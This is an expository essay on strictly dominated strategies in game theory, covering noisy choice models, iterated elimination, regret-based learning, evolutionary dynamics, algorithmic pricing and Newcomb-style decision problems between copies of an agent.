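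Sometimes the mistakes a player is likely to make depend on what the player aims at. In darts, the treble 20 scores the most, but the 20 lies between the 5 and the 1, so a weak player may score more by aiming elsewhere. This is consistent with the rule if the player applies it to aims rather than hits.

An agent that doesn't know its own payoffs has a different reason to try an action that may turn out to be dominated. Suppose that, whatever the other agents do, a familiar action pays 2 every round, and an untested one pays either 4 every round (probability 0.3) or 1 every round (probability 0.7). In a single round, the untested action has an expected payoff of 1.9, so the agent should choose the familiar one. Over ten rounds, the agent can try the untested action once and then keep whichever is better. It expects 1.9 from the trial and 2.6 from each of the other nine rounds, for a total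 of 25.3, compared with 20 from the familiar action alone.

Seven times out of ten, this agent will take an action that is strictly dominated under its true payoffs. It still hasn't broken the rule, because its ignorance about the payoffs adds columns to the matrix, and in one of them the untested action is better. The trial is also valuable for the information it provides. Once the agent knows its payoffs, this justification no longer applies, and it would break the rule if it kept choosing at random in every tenth round. Exploration need not go on for ever. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) proves that, under one family of learning rules, the probability of a dominated action falls to zero even though the agents observe their payoffs with noise.

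### Noisy choice

Economists who study behaviour in experiments often use models in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the standard one. In its most common form, an agent whose actions have expected payoffs *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on takes action *i* with probability

exp(*λu*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*λu*ⱼ),

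and in equilibrium each agent's expected payoffs reflect the noisy choices of the others. The number *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the agent picks at random, and as *λ* grows its choices approach best responses. As Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, notes, dominated actions keep a positive probability at any finite *λ*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent cooperates with probability 50% at *λ* = 0, about 23% at *λ* = 1 and about 0.65% at *λ* = 5.

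Experiments give some reason to want such a model. Hilbe describes a game in which an airline has lost two travellers' luggage and asks each separately to claim between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower claim, but the traveller who claimed less also gets a $5 bonus and the other pays a $5 penalty. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, around 80% of subjects claimed the maximum.

If claims are in whole dollars and money is all that matters, no belief can justify claiming $300. Let *k* be the highest claim that a traveller thinks the other might make. If *k* is $300, claiming $299 has a higher expected payoff than claiming $300. If *k* is lower, claiming *k* is better than claiming $300, because it avoids the penalty when the other also claims *k* and pays the same otherwise. By the equivalence between dominance and beliefs, some mixed strategy strictly dominates the maximum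 claim. But the mistake can cost little, since claiming $299 brings only $4 more against somebody who claims $300. When the experimenters made the bonus and penalty large enough, claims fell towards $180.

Whether noisy choice breaks the rule depends on where the noise comes from. Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, distinguish two readings of it that economists had often conflated. On one, the payoffs in the matrix describe a representative member of a population, and each individual's payoffs differ from these by a random amount that outsiders can't see. In a game about vaccination, for example, the difference might come from a person's health. Every individual takes a best response, but an action that is dominated in the matrix may not be dominated for the person who takes it, because that person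 faces a different decision problem. On the other, the payoffs are fixed and the randomness comes from the agent's limited rationality, so any positive probability on a dominated action breaks the rule.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which reading is right. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that hidden differences in payoffs can account for any pattern of behaviour in any game of this kind, even under strong restrictions on those differences. Someone can therefore always defend the claim that nobody ever plays a dominated action by appealing to hidden payoffs, but the claim then predicts nothing.

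The reading with fixed payoffs has the advantage that data could refute it. It uses regular response functions. *S Equilibrium* (2023) explains that these give every action some probability, and give more to actions with higher expected payoffs. Defecting always has the higher expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a population that cooperated more than half the time would refute the model.

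Models of noisy choice also have a defect that the zero-probability rule avoids. If the other agent is sure to defect and *λ* = 1, the formula gives cooperating a probability of 27%. If cooperating is listed twice under two names, its total probability rises to 42%, although the situation hasn't changed. In Hilbe's example, listing one player's safe option twice moves the prediction from an equilibrium worth $1.80 to each player to one worth $0.90. Hilbe proves that no formula that rates an agent's actions and varies smoothly with the payoffs can both ignore duplicates among the other agent's actions and always rate a strictly dominated action below some other action.

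### Doubts about dominance itself

Philosophers often take dominance for granted when defending other principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. Such an agent would accept a series of trades, paying a little for one of them, and end up with what it started with, but less money. On this argument, the agent is irrational because it has chosen a dominated option. If dominance had exceptions, such arguments would be weaker.

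Pruss, in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, argues that either the rule against choosing strictly dominated actions has exceptions or some very plausible ideas about symmetry are false. One example is a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, positive and negative. In one wager, ticket *n* pays *n*/(1 + |*n*|), which is always between −1 and 1. In a second wager, ticket *n* pays what ticket *n* + 1 paid in the first. The second wager pays more on every ticket, so it strictly dominates the first. But the two differ only in how the tickets are numbered, which shouldn't matter in a fair lottery. Since many philosophers doubt that such a lottery is possible, Pruss constructs a similar pair of wagers for a fair spinner. They differ only in where on the circle zero degrees lies, yet one pays more than the other wherever the spinner stops.

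One could keep dominance and give up the symmetry. Pruss suggests another reply, which is to limit the principle to wagers that somebody could carry out. The spinner construction uses a set of points so irregular that no measurement could show whether the spinner had stopped in it, so nobody could settle the bet.

Neither reply is necessary for finite games, because rearranging a finite list of payoffs leaves their total unchanged and so can't make every one of them larger. The lottery example also depends on there being no positive margin between the wagers. If the second wager beat the first by at least some fixed amount on every ticket, the payoffs would rise by at least that amount from each ticket to the next and would eventually pass any limit. They stay below 1 only because the lead shrinks towards zero.

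Infinity also gives rise to an objection to the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage used to justify maximising expected utility. *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima* describes cases in which the axioms allow an agent to be indifferent between an act and another that is strictly better in a set of cases with positive probability. This can happen only if the act has infinitely many possible outcomes, because Peter Wakker proved in 1993 that dominance holds for acts with finitely many. One could equally take such cases as a reason to trust dominance more than expected payoffs, as Mark Colyvan does in *No expectations* (2006). The paper discusses a game whose payoffs and probabilities are all well defined but whose average payoff is not. An agent can't rank such a game by its expected payoff, but dominance can still give the right answer.

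Newcomb's problem raises a further challenge, one that doesn't involve infinity. A predictor has already filled two boxes based on a forecast of whether the agent will take one or both. Taking both is better whatever the boxes contain, and the usual argument for doing so relies on a principle of causal dominance, which compares options while holding fixed whatever the agent can't affect. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to that principle, but defend taking both boxes on other grounds. The argument for shifting probability away from a dominated action makes the stronger assumption that the agent's choice is not even evidence about what the others do. The same probabilities then apply to both options, so the gain follows by arithmetic.

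## Repeated elimination, and whether learning agents obey the rule

An agent that expects the others to avoid their strictly dominated actions can ignore the columns in which they take them. With fewer columns to compare, more of its own actions may turn out to be dominated. This happens twice in the following game, where Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
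| Down | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

1. Centre gives Column 3 if Row plays Up and 1 if Row plays Down, while Right gives 2 and 0. Centre therefore strictly dominates Right. Nothing else is dominated yet, since Down is Row's best response to Right, and Left is Column's best response to Down.
2. Cross out Right. Up now gives Row 2 or 3, and Down gives 1 in both remaining columns, so Up strictly dominates Down.
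3. Cross out Down. Centre gives Column 3 and Left gives 1, so Centre strictly dominates Left.

Only Up and Centre remain, and each agent gets 3. Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, use George Akerlof's market for used cars as an example. A car is equally likely to be of high, medium or low quality, and only the seller knows which. Buyers value the three kinds at $1,000, $500 and $0, and sellers value them at $800, $400 and $0. Buyers won't pay more than the average value of $500, so the owners of high-quality cars keep them. The remaining cars are worth $250 on average to buyers, who won't pay more than that, so the owners of medium-quality cars keep theirs too. Only the worthless cars are traded, although buyers value the high- and medium-quality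 cars more than their owners do.

### What each round assumes

Crossing out Right requires only the assumption that Column doesn't take dominated actions. To cross out Down, Row also has to know Column's payoffs and that Column avoids dominated actions. To cross out Left, Column has to know that Row knows this. Each further round requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows.

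The later eliminations are therefore less secure than the first. Right is a mistake for Column whatever Row does, but Down is a mistake for Row only if Column is unlikely to play Right. Up has the higher expected payoff if Row believes the probability of Right is below 1/5, and Down does if Row believes it is above 1/3.

Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An agent is *rational* if it takes a best response to some belief. In a finite game, the actions that survive repeated elimination are exactly those that agents might take when the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, credit this justification to work in the 1980s by Bernheim, by Pearce, and by Tan and Werlang.

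An action is strictly dominated exactly when it is never a best response. So each round of elimination removes the actions that are not a best response to any belief about the actions still remaining, and agents with common knowledge of rationality can't take them. When the procedure stops, every remaining action is a best response to some belief about the other agents' remaining actions, which are themselves best responses to such beliefs, so an agent can justify any surviving action with a chain of beliefs in which nobody makes a mistake. Actions with such a justification are called *rationalizable*. With three or more agents, the rationalizable actions match those that survive repeated elimination only if beliefs may treat the others' choices as correlated.

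Common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee that agents' beliefs are correct. In Hi-lo, where two agents only need to match, neither action is dominated, so both actions survive repeated elimination. Row may pick high because it expects Column to pick high, while Column picks low because it expects Row to pick low, and both agents get 0.

### The order of elimination

In finite games, the order in which agents remove strictly dominated actions does not affect the final result. A strictly dominated action has an alternative that does better against every combination of the other agents' actions. If the other agents remove some of their actions first, the alternative still does better against the combinations that remain. If the agent removes the alternative first, it must be dominated by something else, which also dominates the original action.

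Repeated elimination also never removes an action played in any Nash equilibrium, as Pauly (2018) notes in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination*. Every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. The only equilibrium of the game above is therefore Up and Centre.

For weak dominance, the order can matter:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
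| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If Row crosses out Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, and eliminating Left gives Row a payoff of 2. If Row crosses out Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and eliminating Right gives Row a payoff of 1.

The difference also affects computing time. With strict dominance by single actions, a computer can repeatedly remove any dominated action it finds, and the time this takes grows only as a power of the size of the game. With weak dominance, it may have to consider many orders. Pauly notes that deciding whether some order removes a given action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

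Repeated elimination needs more care in infinite games, even with strict dominance. In an example that Chen and colleagues discuss, a single agent names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives it as its payoff. Every choice is dominated because a higher number is always available. If the agent eliminates everything except 0.5 in one round, no remaining action dominates 0.5, so 0.5 wrongly looks like the solution. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting eliminated actions still count as better alternatives. The procedure then eliminates 0.5 too and leaves nothing, which is correct because the agent has no best choice.

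### The Traveler's Dilemma

Many rounds of elimination can lead to a result that is bad for everyone. The standard example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994 with a story about lost luggage. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a version in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two qualities, plus 4 if its own is lower, or plus 2 if they are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9.

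Choosing 6 is better than choosing 7 if the other agent chooses 7 (10 to 9) or 6 (8 to 6). Against 5 or less the two choices tie, so 6 only weakly dominates 7. But a mixed strategy that chooses 6 with probability 0.8, 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1 strictly dominates it:

| The other agent's choice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from choosing 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
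| Expected payoff from the mixed strategy | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

This round removes only 7, because every other number is the best response to the next number up. Once neither agent will choose 7, 6 is no longer a best response to any remaining number, so the next round removes 6, and so on. After seven rounds only 0 is left, and each agent gets 2. Both would have done better by matching at any other number.

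Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also bad for both agents, but a single round of elimination leads to it. An agent can justify defecting without assuming anything about the other agent, whereas justifying a choice of 0 in the Traveler's Dilemma takes a long chain of assumptions about what the other agent knows. The chain is longer still in the luggage version that Goeree and Holt ran in cents, where claims are whole numbers from 180 to 300 and elimination takes 120 rounds to reach 180.

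Most people don't follow the chain when the bonus for the lower claim, and the matching penalty for the higher one, are small. With a bonus of 5 cents, about 80% of Goeree and Holt's subjects claimed the full 300 cents. A subject who followed the chain and claimed 180 cents could have received at most 185. Claiming 299 cents would have earned about 278 on average against the same subjects, even if everybody who didn't claim 300 had claimed 180 (0.8 × 304 + 0.2 × 175). Assuming common knowledge of rationality, which these subjects didn't have, would therefore have cost a player more than 90 cents on average, whereas claiming 300 cents instead of 299 costs at most 5.

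The size of the bonus doesn't change where repeated elimination ends, but it greatly affects what people do. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a web page for running the game in classrooms, cites a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues in which claims could range from 80 to 200 cents. Claims ended up near 200 cents with a bonus of 5 cents and near 80 cents with a bonus of 80 cents.

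### Internal regret

An agent that plays the same game many times could learn to avoid dominated actions without knowing anything about how the other players reason. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff would end up at 0 in the Traveler's Dilemma. In general, whether a learning agent avoids dominated actions depends on how it learns.

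One way to judge a learner is by its *internal regret*. For two actions *a* and *b*, this is the total payoff the agent would have gained by playing *b* in every round in which it played *a*, if the others had done exactly what they did. Suppose that *b* strictly dominates *a* with margin *m*, and that the agent played *a* in *N* rounds. Replacing *a* by *b* would have gained at least *m* in each of them, so the internal regret *R* is at least *Nm*. Therefore

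*N* ≤ *R*/*m*.

If the agent's internal regret is 200 after 10,000 rounds and the margin is 0.5, it has played the dominated action in at most 400 rounds, or 4% of the total, including any rounds spent exploring.

The bound also holds when a mixed strategy dominates *a*, if *R* is the largest internal regret for replacing *a* by any single action. The expected gain from replacing *a* by the mixed strategy is at least *Nm*. This expected gain is a weighted average of the gains from replacing *a* by single actions, so at least one of those gains is at least *Nm*.

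Some learning algorithms guarantee that internal regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the other agents do. For example, if regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds becomes 2,000 after a million. With a margin of 0.5, the agent has played the dominated action at most 4,000 times in those million rounds, or 0.4% of the time.

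When every agent learns in this way, the later rounds of elimination follow too, but with weaker bounds. Take the game with Up and Down again, and suppose that each agent has an internal regret of at most 200 after 10,000 rounds:

- Centre beats Right by at least 1, so Column has played Right at most 200 times.
- Up beats Down by at least 1 unless Column plays Right, in which case Down is better by 4. If Row has played Down *N* times, its regret is at least (*N* − 200) − 4 × 200. This can't exceed 200, so *N* is at most 1,200.
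- Centre beats Left by 2 if Row plays Up and loses to it by 3 if Row plays Down. By the same reasoning, Column has played Left at most 3,100 times.

After a million rounds with a regret of 2,000, the last bound is 31,000, or 3.1% of the rounds instead of 31%. All three shares go to zero, but each elimination can happen only after the earlier ones. If each further step multiplied the bound by five, ten steps would multiply it by almost ten million.

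These figures are only upper limits, but long delays can occur. Wu and colleagues study agents that see only a noisy payoff for the action they took (bandit feedback). The paper constructs a family of games with long chains of eliminations in which a broad class of standard learning algorithms needs exponentially many rounds to finish. Algorithms with low *swap regret*, which is closely related to internal regret, can be just as slow. One cause is that these algorithms keep counting old payoffs, so an action that becomes right at the end of the chain may be held back by a long record of poor results.

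Wu and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that discounts old payoffs at a controlled rate. When all the agents use it, they eliminate all these actions in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This result applies to the agents' play at the end, whereas many guarantees for learning algorithms apply only to the average over all rounds.

### Why low external regret is not enough

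The best-known measure of learning, *external regret*, is weaker. It compares the agent's total payoff with what it would have got by playing the same action in every round. An agent can have no external regret and still play only dominated actions.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show this with a game like the following. Two agents each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each can also choose an inferior version, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter for matching but lowers that agent's payoff by 0.1, so A strictly dominates A⁻ and B strictly dominates B⁻.

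Suppose that both agents play A⁻ in half the rounds and B⁻ in the other half, always at the same time. Each gets 0.9 in every round. An agent that had always played A, or always B, would have matched only half the time and averaged 0.5. So neither agent has any external regret, although every action it took was dominated. Each does have internal regret, because playing A in just the rounds where it played A⁻ would have kept the matches and raised its payoff by 0.1 in each of those rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that replacement alone would have gained 500.

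Something similar can happen in the Traveler's Dilemma. Suppose two agents alternate between both choosing 7 and both choosing 5. They average 8 each, compared with 2 at the end of the elimination. No fixed number would have done better against the same opponent: 4 and 5 would have averaged 8, 6 would have averaged 7.5, and 7 would have averaged 7. Yet half the time both agents choose 7, which the first round of elimination removes.

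Low external regret therefore doesn't rule out playing dominated actions. However, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of learners designed to have low external regret stops playing strictly dominated actions in games with two agents. One member of the class is regret matching, in which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to how much better it would have done by always playing it. The proof relies on how these algorithms choose their actions, not just on their low regret.

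### Populations that adapt

Evolutionary game theory studies learning in a whole population. Each member uses one action, and actions that do well become more common because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. In the standard model, the *replicator dynamic*, the share *x*ᵢ of the population that uses action *i* changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*),

where *F*ᵢ is the current payoff of action *i* and *F̄* is the average payoff in the population.

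Strictly dominated actions die out in this model if every action is present at the start. The equation implies that the ratio *x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ changes at the percentage rate *F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ. If action *i* dominates action *j* with margin *m*, this rate is at most −*m*, so the ratio shrinks at least as fast as exp(−*mt*). With a margin of 0.5 and equal shares at the start, action *j* is less than 1% as common as action *i* by time 10.

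Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator dynamic eliminates actions that another single action dominates. *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (Samuelson and Zhang, 1992) extended this result to a broad class of models based on imitation, in which actions with higher payoffs always have higher percentage growth rates. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) identified a class of models that also eliminates actions dominated only by a mixed strategy.

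These results are fragile, however. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that strictly dominated actions survive in some games under every model that meets four conditions:

- The shares change at rates that depend continuously on the payoffs and on the current shares.
- Away from equilibrium, growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated.
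- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- If an action that nobody uses is a best response, some members begin to use it.

The replicator dynamic violates the last two conditions, since nobody can copy an action that nobody uses. A model in which members always switch to an exact best response eliminates dominated actions too, but it violates the first condition, because a tiny change in payoffs can change the action that every switching member chooses.

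Hofbauer and Sandholm illustrate the survival of a dominated action with a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. The population never settles down, and rock, paper and scissors each become common in turn. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth action, a "feeble twin" of scissors, which always gets the payoff of scissors minus a fixed amount *d*, so scissors dominates it with margin *d*.

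In one of their models, members switch to actions that currently pay more than their own, at a rate proportional to the difference. Whenever scissors does well, the twin does nearly as well and attracts many members from worse actions. Members also leave the twin for scissors, but slowly if *d* is small. Before these losses add up, the population cycles back to a state where scissors does well, and the twin gains new users.

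With payoffs of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the twin's share keeps returning to at least 10% of the population for any *d* up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for any *d* up to 0.66. If members instead compare an action's payoff with the population's average, these limits are 0.14 and 0.22. In a similar game, the twin survives even when the replicator dynamic has nine tenths of the weight and switching by direct comparison has one tenth.

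Hofbauer and Sandholm expect agents to avoid actions they know are dominated. Their results apply to large, complicated games in which agents follow rules of thumb and can't make the comparison that would reveal the dominance. The results also require that play never settles. If play settles, payoffs stop changing, even simple rules find the best actions, and agents no longer play dominated ones.

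Imitation doesn't guarantee elimination either. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, show that dominated actions can survive when the way people imitate favours rare actions or common ones, because this advantage can make up for a lower payoff.

### Learning to set prices

When two firms let algorithms set their prices, repeated elimination is bad for the sellers but good for their customers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported simulations in which two pricing algorithms usually learned to charge more than the competitive price without being programmed to collude. They typically captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. The algorithms used *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot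 Collude*, identify a large class of learners that can't collude in this way.

In their model, two sellers offer equally good products that cost *c* per unit to make. If one charges *p* and the other *p*′, the first seller's share of the customers is

exp(−*μp*) / [exp(−*μp*) + exp(−*μp*′) + *α*],

and its profit is *p* − *c* times that share. The number *μ* measures how sensitive customers are to price, and *α* how attractive it is to buy nothing. The cheaper seller gets more of the customers, but not all of them. There is one competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone. If *α* = 0, so that everybody buys from one seller or the other, this price is *c* + 2/*μ*.

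Low external regret does not prevent collusion in this model. Nisan and Zerah prove that learners with no external regret can keep their prices above any given level. Let *c* = 0, *μ* = 1 and *α* = 0, so that the competitive price is 2 and each seller earns 1 per round at that price. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in the same ten rounds out of every eleven, and 30 in the other. Each then earns about 2.73 per round. The best fixed price, about 26.75, would have earned about 2.34, because it attracts almost no customers while the other seller charges 3. The sellers change their prices together, as the players do in the game with A⁻ and B⁻, and a fixed price cannot change with them.

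The condition that does prevent collusion is that agents rarely play actions with a consistently bad record. Nisan and Zerah call an action *δ-dominated* up to a given round if a single other action would have done strictly better in all but a share *δ* of the rounds so far. An agent is *domination-avoiding* if, for every positive *ε*, there is a positive *δ* such that in the long run the agent plays *δ*-dominated actions in at most a share *ε* of the rounds, whatever the others do.

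They prove that if all the agents in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play any action that repeated elimination removes goes to zero. Here, an action is eliminated only if another single action strictly dominates it. A strictly dominated action does worse than its alternative in every round, so the agents almost stop playing it. An action that was good only against the abandoned one then does worse than some alternative in nearly every round, so the agents almost stop playing that too.

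In the pricing game, elimination removes prices from both ends of the sellers' list. While the highest remaining price is well above the competitive one, the next price down brings more profit against every price the other seller might still charge, so the highest is eliminated. The lowest prices are eliminated in the same way. If neighbouring prices on the list are at most *g* apart, only prices within 2*g* of the competitive price survive. Two domination-avoiding sellers therefore end up charging prices in that range in almost every round.

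Many common learners are domination-avoiding, including all those with no internal regret and all those that drop actions whose average payoff so far is clearly below the best. An agent that uses a finite amount of extra information, such as the last round's prices, is still domination-avoiding if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each possible value of that information. Nisan and Zerah ran simulations with 15 possible prices and a million rounds, in which two standard domination-avoiding algorithms settled at the competitive price.

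The theorem describes only the long run and gives no estimate of how many rounds the agents need. Its main limitation, according to Nisan and Zerah, is that it excludes agents with foresight. A domination-avoiding agent can't keep choosing an action that is worse in nearly every round, even if the action leads to higher profits later. Q-learners can, because they count future profits as well as the current one. They can learn that the other seller charges low prices after a price cut, and so keep their own price high. A lower price would have been better in any single round, whatever the other seller charged, but the high price need not be dominated over many rounds because the other seller's later prices depend on it.

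## When the others' choices are tied to one's own

A Q-learning seller can affect its rival's later prices because the rival sees what the seller charges. Choices can also be tied when neither agent can see or affect the other. If two computers in separate rooms run the same program on the same inputs, they will do the same thing. The argument for giving a dominated action zero probability relied on there being no such ties.

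### Two kinds of independence

Comparing payoffs column by column can mislead an agent whose choice affects which column it ends up in. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Not studying is more fun whether the student passes or fails, so it is better in both columns. But suppose passing is worth 10, the fun is worth 1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Studying then has an expected payoff of 8, and not studying has an expected payoff of only 4.

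The columns have to be independent of the agent's choice, but this can mean two things. They are *causally independent* if the choice has no influence on them. They are *probabilistically independent* if learning what the agent chose would leave their probabilities unchanged. The student's columns are independent in neither sense. The actions of two copies are causally but not probabilistically independent, since each copy's action is evidence about the other's.

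*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the two requirements lead to different theories of rational choice. A dominance argument against a copy is sound under *causal decision theory*, which requires only causal independence, but not under *evidential decision theory*, which requires probabilistic independence. Under both theories, agents should maximise expected payoff, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it.

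### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which the theories disagree. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both.

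Taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one, because it brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey that *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

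### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Suppose that two agents with the same decision procedure play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *q* be the probability that the second agent does the same as the first, whichever action the first takes. If the first agent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3*q*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which is when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

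| Probability that the other agent does the same | 0.5 | 5/7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, given that the agent cooperates | 1.5 | 2.14 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Expected payoff, given that the agent defects | 3 | 2.14 | 1.4 | 1 |

Cooperating can have the higher expected payoff, although it is worse in both columns, because the probability of each column depends on the agent's action. At *q* = 0.9, an agent that cooperates expects 2.7. If it could defect while the other agent still cooperated with probability 0.9, it would expect 4.6. But its defecting is evidence that the other agent is defecting too, so its probability of getting 5 rather than 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and it expects only 1.4.

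Two agents can make the same choice often without their choices being tied. If 80% of people defect, someone who defects matches a random opponent 80% of the time, but someone who cooperates matches only 20% of the time. To allow for this, let *s* be the probability that the other agent cooperates if the first one does, and *t* the probability that it defects if the first one does. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when 3*s* + 4*t* > 5. If the choices are independent, *s* + *t* is 1, so 3*s* + 4*t* can't be more than 4. The amount by which *s* + *t* exceeds 1 measures how strongly the choices are tied.

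People rarely meet opponents whose choices are almost certain to match their own. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that copying software is normal, and that different people might have copies of the same AI agent act for them.

### Why the two problems may be one

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and also receives $1,000,000 if the partner leaves their $1,000. Neither prisoner can affect whether they receive the million. The only apparent difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on what a partner does instead of on a forecast.

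Lewis removes this difference in steps. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast if the million depends on some process whose result would be good evidence of what the agent will do. One such process is putting a replica of the agent in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the easiest one to find is another person who faces the same choice, such as the partner.

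The theories can disagree even when the partner is a poor replica of the agent. In Lewis's game, taking the thousand always gains exactly $1,000, so the theories disagree whenever the average of *s* and *t* exceeds 0.5005. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, disagreement requires a much stronger tie between the choices, because the gain from defecting is large compared with the 2 points by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. If the partner is too unlike the agent to reach the threshold, both theories recommend defecting. Lewis still calls this a version of Newcomb's problem, but one without conflict.

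Lewis's argument shows that someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. It doesn't settle whether one should do either. Lewis himself would take both boxes, and would defect no matter how similar the partners were.

### The case for defecting against a copy

A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the copy's action doesn't depend causally on the agent's. Let *r* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Defecting then gains the agent 1 + *r*, which is positive for every *r*, so the agent doesn't need to know *r*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", because it is a sign that the copy cooperates but doesn't cause the copy to do so.

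On this view, the agent can still take the evidence into account. Stalnaker (1980) notes that someone who has rationally taken both boxes should then bet that the million isn't there. Taking one box would have made the opposite bet reasonable, but it wouldn't have changed what was in the box.

People who take only one box end up richer, which is the obvious objection to taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor gave those people better options, and that anyone facing two boxes does best by taking both. This reply seems weaker when the other agent is a copy, because no outsider is rewarding one kind of agent. If the copy cooperates, it does so because of the same reasoning that leads the agent to cooperate.

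Leslie (1991) imagines having an exact double in another half of the universe. Throwing a stone here ensures that the double throws one there, which Leslie calls "quasi-causing" the double's throw. Leslie thinks quasi-causation is as good as true causation for making sure that something gets done. A causal decision theorist can accept that the double's action is certain to match the agent's and still deny that the agent has any control over it. The two sides disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it considers acting differently.

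### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Agents who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem miss out on a million dollars, but they don't lose anything they already had. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which a causal decision theorist does. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer's gains in dollars are:

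| | Seller predicted Box 1 | Seller predicted Box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy Box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box the buyer picks contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so buying loses 25 cents on average. An evidential decision theorist therefore buys neither box. But a causal decision theorist uses the probabilities from before the choice. Since at least one box contains $3 in every column, one of the boxes must have at least an even chance of containing $3, however the buyer divides the probability among the columns. That box appears to be worth at least $1.50.

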